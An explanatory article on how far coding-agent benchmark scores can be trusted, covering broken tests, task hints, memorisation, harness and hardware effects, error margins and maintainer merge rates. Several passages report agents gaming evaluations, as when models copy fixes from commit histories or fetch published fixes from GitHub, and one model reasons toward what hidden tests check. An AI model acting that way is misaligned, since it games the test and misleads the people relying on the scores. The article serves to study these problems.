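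From this sample, the researchers estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which would have inflated the resolve rates by about six points. Half of the 22 incorrect patches passed every developer test, so running all of those tests would not have caught them. Weak tests can also change the gap between tools. Discarding every patch that differs from the gold patch shrinks Learn-by-interact's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2, though it also removes many patches that may be correct.

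These tools are much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the 11% does not apply to current scores. Newer agents may make fewer such mistakes, but PatchDiff used a small model from 2024 to write its tests, and a stronger one would probably find more differences.

### How much a task description should give away

A benchmark can compensate for an overly strict test by telling the agent what the test requires. For example, if the tests import a function by name, the task description can include that name. But the more details a benchmark copies from the gold patch, the less work it leaves to the agent. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, an October 2026 study by IBM researchers, calls these added details "hints" and measures both sides of the trade-off.

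One of its examples is a SWE-bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. The task is to add a function that picks a suitable locale, the setting that controls language and character encoding. The shorter hint gives the function's name (`get_best_parsable_locale`), its arguments (`module, preferences=None`) and the path of the new file that should contain it. The hidden tests depend on these details, and an agent could hardly guess them all. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also gives the shell command to run, the locales to prefer and the exception to raise, all of which the task could have left to the agent.

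The researchers looked for the smallest set of names that would make the tests fair. They included a new name only if the gold patch defines it and the tests use it, or the reverse. On 131 Python tasks from Pro, this method averaged 1.2 names per task, compared with 4.8, 7.7 and 17.2 for three broader methods. They then ran three models on the tasks, listing each name with its type, location and arguments where applicable.

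| Model | No hints | Fewest names | Three broader selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% to 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.4% | 13.0% | 19.8% to 22.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.1% | 15.3% | 16.0% to 22.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna gets most of the benefit from the few names that the tests need. They raise the number of tasks it solves from 77 to 91, and the broader selections add only one to four more. Since each model attempted each task once, a difference that small could be chance. The two weaker models gain more from the extra names, so Luna's lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash is 56.5 points with the shortest lists and 50.4 with the longest. The amount of detail in a description can therefore affect a comparison between models as well as their scores.

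Descriptions of what the new code should do can have a much larger effect. In a separate test on 68 of the Pro tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 10.3% without hints, 29.4% with names, locations and arguments, and 72.1% with descriptions of behaviour added. Some of the last gain probably came from leaked parts of the solution, because the language model that wrote the descriptions could see the gold patch. The size of the effect is also uncertain. DeepSeek resolved only 27.9% when given the same kinds of information in a different layout, and Luna did worse with the descriptions than without them.

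Supplying the names that the tests expect also fixes only one kind of fault. It would let a correct solution to pylint-4551 pass, but the description of sympy-18199 leaves out whole behaviours that the tests check. A benchmark's maintainers have to add those behaviours to the description or remove the tests for them. Either choice changes the task, and a longer description makes it less like the brief requests that people write at work.

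### Memorised answers

A model that saw the fix during training may solve a task without a hint. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that it would implement it because the hidden tests would check for new behaviour. The repository in the task predates the parameter, so this information must have come from the model's training data. OpenAI traces it to Django's release notes, so the model may not have seen the benchmark's answer.

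OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised answers. For each Verified task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns with each model to draw out memorised details, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its questions. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts that the company published.

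All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes, but the published examples differ in strength:

- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about logins without a username. It supplied the condition from the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`, although the prompt did not mention passwords.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and the benchmark's name. It reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames from the gold patch.
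- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it from the astronomy library Astropy, word for word. But the fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the old version of the file, which every agent receives with the task. The quotation shows that Opus had memorised the file, and the prompt had already told it what the fix was about.

This kind of probe can show that a model has seen an answer, but it cannot show that a model hasn't, because a model that fails to recite a fix it has seen may still write it more easily. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the 500 answers each model could reproduce. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

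Another method looks for signs of copying in the patches that models submit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a screen in which an AI auditor compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model wrote it from memory. The auditor counts identical code as evidence if there were other ways to write it, and it also counts distinctive comments. It ignores overlap that any competent programmer would produce. If it flags any attempt by any of the models under comparison, Anthropic removes the task and recalculates all the models' scores.

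This removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks on each of three benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, at the cutoff Anthropic uses as its reference. Mythos Preview had originally led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro, and its lead narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and it reports similar gains on internal tests that were never in the training data.

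The conclusion is reasonable for the gap between those two models, but Anthropic also found signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. The screen would miss a model that wrote its own code but remembered which file to change, or that a parameter should be called `edit_only`.

Answers can also leak while the agent is working, even if the model never saw them in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A benchmark's maintainers can prevent this by deleting later commits from the container and blocking internet access. Anyone with the agent's logs can also search them for commands that read the commit history.

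### What fresh, private and held-out tasks can fix

A common response to contamination is to use tasks that the model cannot have seen. There are several ways to do this, and each protects against something different:

| Type of task | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh: written or collected after the model's training data | The model cannot have trained on the fix | Later models may train on it once it is public |
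| Private: from code that its owner has never published | The model is unlikely to have seen the code or the fix | Outsiders cannot check the tests |
| Held-out: the benchmark's maintainers keep the tasks secret | Developers cannot tune a model to those particular tasks | If the code is public, the model may have seen the original fix |

SWE-bench Pro has both held-out and private tasks. The held-out tasks come from public projects, so the code changes are public even though Scale AI keeps its selection secret. For the public tasks, Deng and colleagues relied on copyleft licences to discourage training, but OpenAI's probes suggest that this only partly worked. OpenAI recommends password-protecting public tasks and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that help developers find the tasks and remove them from their training data.

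Private tasks are expensive to obtain, so private benchmarks tend to be small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents only ten tasks, from codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. The tasks include billing and tax calculations, which makes the benchmark one of the closest matches to the billing team's own system. The best result is 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness. Each of the eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task about eight times, for 640 runs in total. Repeating the attempts gives a better estimate for those ten tasks, but one unusual or faulty task can still move the score by up to ten points.

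A low score on a private set does not prove that memorisation inflated the public scores, because the private tasks may be harder. New tasks can also have faulty tests. A new task with a test like the one in pylint-4551 would reject correct solutions as often, and perhaps more often, since no model could have memorised the name it requires.

### The ceiling check

Tasks that an audit finds nearly impossible to pass should limit how high an honest score can go. OpenAI called the 82 flawed problems in Verified, 16.4% of its 500, extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%.

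Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard puts Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026. That means 485 passes and 15 failures. Even if all 15 failures were among the flawed problems, Opus 5 must have passed the rest of them:

`flawed problems passed ≥ flawed problems − total failures = 82 − 15 = 67`

The same leaderboard has 17 entries above 83.6%, with models from several developers, so this result is not unique to Claude. The result has at least three possible explanations.

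**The models remember the answers.** django-14725 shows that this happens, and all the developers can train on the same public repositories. Anthropic's screen flagged 8% to 15% of each benchmark, which would be 40 to 75 tasks on Verified. That is about the right number, but Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged tasks are among OpenAI's 82, and its screen covered earlier models.

**The models guess what the tests require.** A model may be able to infer a name missing from the description from the project's naming conventions, and a thorough programmer might extend `nthroot_mod` further than the issue asks. The IBM researchers' 68 Pro tasks, whose tests all depend on a new name, provide some evidence for this. Without hints, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 38 of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash seven and MiniMax M2.5 two. Stronger models may be better at guessing, but some of the names could have been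 in the descriptions, and Luna may have memorised some of the fixes.

**Some flaws do not prevent a pass.** A strict test rejects many correct solutions, but it accepts one that happens to follow the original design. OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 in some runs. "Impossible" was probably too strong for at least some of these problems.

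These explanations all predict that Opus 5 passes most of the flawed problems, so we cannot use the arithmetic to choose between them. The true answer is probably a mixture. To separate them, we would need to read the 67 or more passing patches or change the tasks. For example, we could rename `get_annotation` to something equally natural in both the gold patch and the tests. A model that guesses should find the new name about as often as the old one, while a model that has memorised the fix would keep writing `get_annotation`. Anthropic did something similar with a benchmark of questions about charts, altering 100 questions so that the correct answers changed. The models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memorisation cannot have helped them much.

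The same check works on SWE-bench Pro if tasks with low-coverage tests are excluded, since those tests make passing easier. That leaves about 170 broken tasks by the agent review's count and about 180 by the engineers'. Mythos 5 averaged 80.3% over five runs, or about 144 failures per run, so it must have passed at least 26 of the broken tasks by the first count and 36 by the second. This is much weaker evidence of memorisation or guessing than on Verified. Faulty tasks could also account for all of Mythos 5's failures, in which case a better model might have little room to improve on the original Pro.

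The tasks that high-scoring models still fail can also point to faults. On Verified, Vals AI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved all 45 of the tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour, but missed 18 of the 455 shorter ones. A model at the limit of its ability would probably fail more of the long tasks, so some of those 18 may have faulty tests. The pattern is only a hint, because Opus 5 did slightly worse on the tasks of one to four hours than on the shorter ones.

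### Auditing the tasks that decide a comparison

The billing team cannot have five engineers review each of 642 tasks, but a small sample will almost always reveal a serious problem. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a random sample of ten will include at least one broken task 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A sample with no broken tasks is weaker evidence, because even if 30 random tasks are all sound, the true rate of broken tasks could still be as high as about 10%.

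The team mainly wants to know which candidate is better, so it should then read the tasks that only one of the two agents solved. A fault in one of these tasks directly affects the lead, while a faulty task that both agents fail lowers both scores but leaves the difference in solved tasks unchanged. To identify the tasks where results differ, the team needs each agent's result on every task, ideally with the patches and logs.

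Suppose the first agent solves 45 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 30 that the first fails. The first agent then leads by 15 tasks out of 642, or 2.3 percentage points. The team reads those 75 tasks without looking at which agent passed, and rejects 14 because their tests depend on details an agent could not have known. If 12 of those were wins for the first agent and two for the second, the first agent's lead falls to five tasks (33 against 28) out of the remaining 628, or 0.8 percentage points.

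Before reading either patch, the reviewers should compare each task's tests with its description and the old code, as OpenAI's engineers did. They can then run the project's full test suite on the patch that passed, check that patch for comments or helper names that match the gold patch too closely, and search the log for commands that read later commits. If most of the first agent's lead comes from tasks that fail these checks, the team should treat the two agents as tied on this benchmark.

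## Separating the model from its harness, its settings and chance

Two scores on the same sound tasks may not be comparable. The billing team's candidates may have run in different harnesses, with different time limits and amounts of memory, and one may have had a lucky run. Any of these can move a resolve rate by several points, so the model that ranks higher on a leaderboard isn't necessarily better.

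### One model in several harnesses

Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries from the first half of 2026 that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate is 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 79.8% in another harness, ForgeCode. The stated error margins for these two entries are under three points, so chance can't explain the 21.8-point gap.

The harness may not explain all of it either. Teams submit their own entries to such leaderboards, and two entries with the same labels can use different versions and settings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found three entries on SWE-bench Verified that paired the same harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but resolved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Scores also depend on how well the adapter connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*,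 cite a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

Controlled experiments from October 2026 found smaller differences. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. Dan and colleagues ran three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a third harness, Pi. The table shows the gap between each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses on the larger task sets.

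| Model | Tasks | Best harness minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 642 from Pro V2 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 642 from Pro V2 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 642 from Pro V2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (two runs) | 445 from Verified | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 from Verified | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 445 from Verified | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 445 from Verified | 9.2 |

Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed, which earlier harness comparisons had rarely done. On the 45 hardest Verified tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%.

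The large gaps are specific to particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode was the worst harness for Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. The Qwen result is probably due to how OpenCode handles long responses. Each harness limits the length of a single response. When a response is cut off, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the cutoff, and 33 of those failed. This design would have little effect on the score of a model that writes shorter responses.

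### How much of the score belongs to the model

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimates the model's share from public leaderboard results. The method uses a logistic formula like the one behind Epoch AI's index, but it splits each system's ability into three parts:

`ability = model + harness + this particular pairing`

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model accounts for 88% of the variance in ability, the harness for 8% and the pairing of the two for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%, but they are based on only 35 runs, and the interval for the harness share is 2% to 39%. Bulut had to leave out most of the Verified entries because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, so the effects of model and harness can't be separated. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar balance across many benchmarks, with the range of model effects 5.2 times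 that of harness effects.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue the opposite for leading models on long tasks. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 Verified tasks in three harnesses of their own design, twice each. Scores rose by 8.5 to 13.0 points from the simplest harness to the fullest, which adds retries, self-checks and rollback. Within one harness, the models were only 2.5 to 5.0 points apart. The order of two models also reversed in six of nine comparisons, though three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

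Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Bulut's data include weak and strong models from several years, so the model is bound to explain most of the spread. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were nearly equal, which leaves little for the model to explain. Their limit of 50 steps per attempt may also have made the harness more important, since DeepSeek V4 Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hard tasks. The model will probably decide the result if the billing team is comparing a leading model with a much weaker one. The harness could matter as much when both models are leading ones, and the team should then test each model in the harness it would actually use.

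### Reasoning effort, limits and cost

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. Higher effort usually costs more and takes longer. For CursorBench, a benchmark from the makers of the code editor Cursor, Epoch AI lists each effort level of a model separately, with its cost, steps and tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. Many tables show only one effort level per model. In the results of Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ran at "xhigh" effort and Claude Fable 5.1 at "high", so the 0.3-point gap between them may reflect the settings as well as the models.

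The effect of reasoning effort can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han switched off Qwen3.6's reasoning, its score on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Eleven points is only five tasks, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

Time limits matter most for slow agents. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks, and its patches passed on 65 of them. If the benchmark had counted a timeout as a failure, the same patches would have scored about 85% instead of 95%.

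The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, can also limit an attempt. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code and OpenCode summarise it to make room, but mini-SWE-agent stops. This ended 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hard tasks. Most of these attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so the effect on its score was small.

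Harness choice can change the cost far more than the resolve rate. The useful figure is the cost per solved task, because it includes the money spent on failures:

`cost per solved task = cost of all attempts ÷ number of tasks solved`

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at the hard tasks and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. But the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per solved task differed by only 14% between the cheapest and most expensive harnesses.

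It is hard to predict which harness will use fewer tokens. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet DeepSeek V4 Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and every step resends the conversation so far.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a much larger gap in token use. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For each model, the harnesses' pass rates were at most eight points apart, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. Part of that difference may arise because the harnesses count tokens differently, so the provider's bill is a better basis for comparing costs than a harness's own counter.

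### Infrastructure noise

An agent needs memory and processing power to install packages, compile code and run tests. Anthropic noticed that its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

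Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, and described the experiment in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

| Resources | Container errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit (1×) | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommendation (3×) | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

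The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect. Up to 3×, extra resources prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond 3×, the score rose faster than the errors fell, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many large Python libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

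The effect depends on the benchmark. Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and the score rose by only 1.54 points with five times the baseline memory. The company advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This rule is sensible for Terminal-Bench but cautious for SWE-bench if memory is the only difference.

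Gorinova and colleagues also write that AI21, an AI company, found in more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs that container allocation, orchestration and random seeds change the pass rate even when the model and harness stay the same. But they don't describe how the runs were compared or say how large the effects were, so Anthropic's experiment is a better guide to how much infrastructure matters.

Infrastructure can also change which tasks are scored. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved.

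### The margin of error of one score

Even with identical setups, a score has a margin of error because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks its builders could have chosen. The standard error measures how far the score would typically move with a different random selection of similar tasks. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, on *n* tasks:

`standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)`

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks:

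1. Multiply the success and failure rates: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
2. Divide by the number of tasks: 0.16 / 500 = 0.00032.
3. Take the square root: 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.
4. Multiply by 1.96 for a 95% interval: ±3.5 points.

The agent's success rate on tasks of this kind is therefore plausibly between 76.5% and 83.5%. With 50 tasks, the margin would be ±11 points. Halving any margin takes four times as many tasks.

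This formula works poorly near 0% and 100%. For Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, it gives an interval of 98.8% to 100.0%. Dan and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which allows for a score near 100% having less room above it than below, and get 98.4% to 99.8%. Neither interval accounts for differences in harness, effort or hardware.

### What repeated runs can reduce

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks (60,000 attempts). Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next token.

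Small differences between attempts grow because each step depends on the previous ones. In two attempts at a Django task, one model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but the tasks stay the same. The variance of an average score (its squared standard error) has two parts:

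`variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs ÷ number of runs`

In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The standard-error formula gives 2.15 points for a single run, which includes both sources of variation. Subtracting the variance between runs (2.15² − 1.1²) leaves about 3.4 for the choice of tasks. The 95% margin then shrinks slowly:

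| Number of runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 points |
| 10 | ±3.7 points |
| Unlimited | ±3.6 points |

Ten attempts at the same task provide little information about other tasks, so ten attempts at each of 500 tasks are not 5,000 independent results. Treating them as independent is a common mistake, and it would give a margin of ±1.3 points, which is too narrow. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a pharmacology benchmark with three attempts per task, avoids this by averaging the attempts at each task and calculating the interval from those averages.

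Repeated runs are more useful for the narrower question of which agent does better on these particular tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the median variation they observed, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference requires about nine runs per agent, and a one-point difference requires 36.

### Comparing two agents task by task

A task that both agents solve, or both fail, gives no information about which is better. When Liu and colleagues analysed the July 2026 Verified leaderboard, the top two entries had each solved 396 tasks. They had solved 378 of the same tasks and failed 86 of the same tasks. Of the remaining 36, each had solved 18 that the other failed.

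A paired comparison uses only these disagreements. If the two agents are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the exact McNemar test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Liu and colleagues applied it to each of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty and found no significant differences. The neighbours may still differ in quality, but 500 tasks are too few to show it.

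The size of the lead needs an interval too. If the first agent alone solves *b* tasks and the second alone solves *c*, out of *n*:

`lead = (b − c) / n`

`standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n`

Suppose one agent scores 80% and another 77% on the same 500 tasks. If we have only the totals, we have to treat the scores as independent, and the lead is 3.0 ± 5.1 points. If we also know that the first agent alone solved 40 tasks and the second alone solved 25, the lead is 3.0 ± 3.1 points. Comparing the agents task by task removes much of the uncertainty, though the interval still just includes zero.

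A difference between harnesses can also be significant in one run but not over repeated runs. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice in each of the three harnesses on 445 Verified tasks. In the first run, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a significant difference on the paired test (p = 0.024, after correction for testing several pairs). Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

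### Solving a task at least once or every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Suppose it has an 80% chance of solving a certain task, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts:

- The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.
- The chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Researchers call the first figure pass@k and the second pass^k, where *k* is the number of attempts. This arithmetic doesn't work on a benchmark's average, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest would score 80% on both measures. If all tasks were equally hard for Devstral-2, its average of 63.5% would imply a 99.4% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 10% chance of five successes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 76.2% and 49.1%.

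They estimated these figures from ten attempts per task by asking what would happen if one picked five of the ten at random. If an agent succeeded on *c* of *m* attempts:

`at least one success in k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)`

`k successes in k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)`

Here C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *m*. If eight of ten attempts succeed, every choice of five includes at least one success, and 56 of the 252 choices (22%) contain only successes. An estimate for one task is rough, but the average over hundreds of tasks is much more reliable.

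Solving a task at least once in several attempts matters only if something can pick out the good attempt. The hidden tests do that on a benchmark, but on the billing system a reviewer or a strong test suite would have to. Reading five patches to find a good one may take longer than writing the fix.

When nobody checks the results, extra attempts don't help, because there is no way to know which one to keep. For a single unattended change, the relevant figure is the average success rate on one attempt. For a job that the agent repeats unattended, such as updating tax tables every month, the team needs it to succeed every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success each month would get through five months without an error only about a third of the time.

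### What to include in a score report

| Information | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, harness and version | The same model can score several points apart in two harnesses |
| Reasoning effort, and limits on time, steps and output | A lower limit can turn a pass into a failure |
| Benchmark version, and which tasks ran | Missing or revised tasks change the score |
| Memory and processors, and what happens when a container exceeds its share | Container errors can look like the agent's failures |
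| Network access | An agent with web access may download the original fix |
| Attempts per task, and how the evaluators chose among them | The best of five attempts is not comparable with a single attempt |
| Result of every attempt at every task | Readers can then make paired comparisons and calculate intervals |
| Cost per solved task | Similar scores can have very different prices |

Network access can matter a great deal. Before Liu and Han blocked the web in their runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

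Few publications give all of this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers eight papers on agent benchmarks, and none of them reports the cost of running the models or fully specifies the harness. Zhang and colleagues propose a standard "Harness Card" that would also list the agent's tools, its retry rules and when a person must approve an action.

### How a three-point lead can disappear

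Suppose the billing team is choosing between the agents that scored 80% and 77% on 500 tasks. The score reports show that the first agent ran at high effort with no memory limit, and the second at medium effort with a strict limit. The team reruns both in the same harness, with the same effort setting, memory limit and time limit.

This time the first agent solves 397 tasks and the second 390. The first alone solves 36 and the second alone solves 29, so the lead is 1.4 ± 3.2 points. Matching the settings has removed about half of the original lead, although some of that change could be chance. The team then repeats both runs with nothing changed, and the first agent solves 391 tasks and the second 394. Over the two runs they average 394 and 392, a lead of 0.4 points.

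Either agent could still be about two points better than the other. A difference that small may matter less than the price. If an attempt costs $1.00 with the first agent and $0.50 with the second, a solved task costs about $1.27 with the first and $0.64 with the second.

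## Judging whether a passing change fits the project

After matched reruns, the billing team's two candidates solve almost the same share of benchmark tasks, but they may leave reviewers very different amounts of work. A change can pass every hidden test even if it duplicates a function the project already has, puts new code in the wrong module or skips a step the project requires. The resolve rate counts such a change as a success, although reviewers would send it back.

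### How often maintainers would merge a passing patch

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. It had recruited four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest), who together reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests on 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

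METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the historical fix. The maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub without being told who or what had written it. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this assumption, maintainers read 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

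The review differed from a real one in two ways. The usual automated checks on pull requests could not run in the old repositories, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also made the standard easier to meet by asking them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough to merge. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged long before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches. Agent patches of the same quality would likely also fall well short of 100%, so METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%.

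Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 70 of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 34:

1. The score from the tests is 70%. It needs no adjustment, because every gold patch passes.
2. The unadjusted acceptance rate is 34%.
3. The adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%.
4. The gap between tests and maintainers is 20 points after the adjustment, and 36 without it.

The adjusted gap averaged 24.2 points across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness.

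The 68% rate for gold patches is also uncertain, since it comes from only 47 patches. The standard error formula gives a margin of ±13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. METR also reports an unadjusted gap of 34.9 points, and the two gaps together imply that the agents averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers. With those averages, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 points if the true rate for gold patches were 55%, the low end of the margin.

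Dividing by the rate for gold patches also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good agent patch as a good human one. A maintainer might have recognised a gold patch, because its code is already in the project, and been more likely to accept it. That would have raised the 68% and made the agents look somewhat worse.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference may come from the reviewers as much as the projects. Either way, the billing team can't estimate its merge rate by subtracting 24 points from a public score.

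### Why the maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers could choose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for faulty behaviour, not style. Wang and colleagues, using differential testing on patches for Verified tasks, also found that some passing patches were wrong.

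The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the problem. They accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's patches, though many tasks moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. The type of problem affects how much correction a change will need. A reviewer can often fix poor style in minutes, but a patch based on a misunderstanding of the issue may have to be rewritten from scratch.

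METR's evidence that the acceptance rate is rising more slowly than the test score is much weaker than its evidence for the gap between them. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Among only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score, though that result is noisy too.

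### Would better prompting or newer models close the gap?

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. METR thinks better prompting would probably resolve many of the problems with quality and project standards. This is plausible for rules the agent didn't know about, but less convincing for patches that failed to fix the issue, since the agent already had the issue's text.

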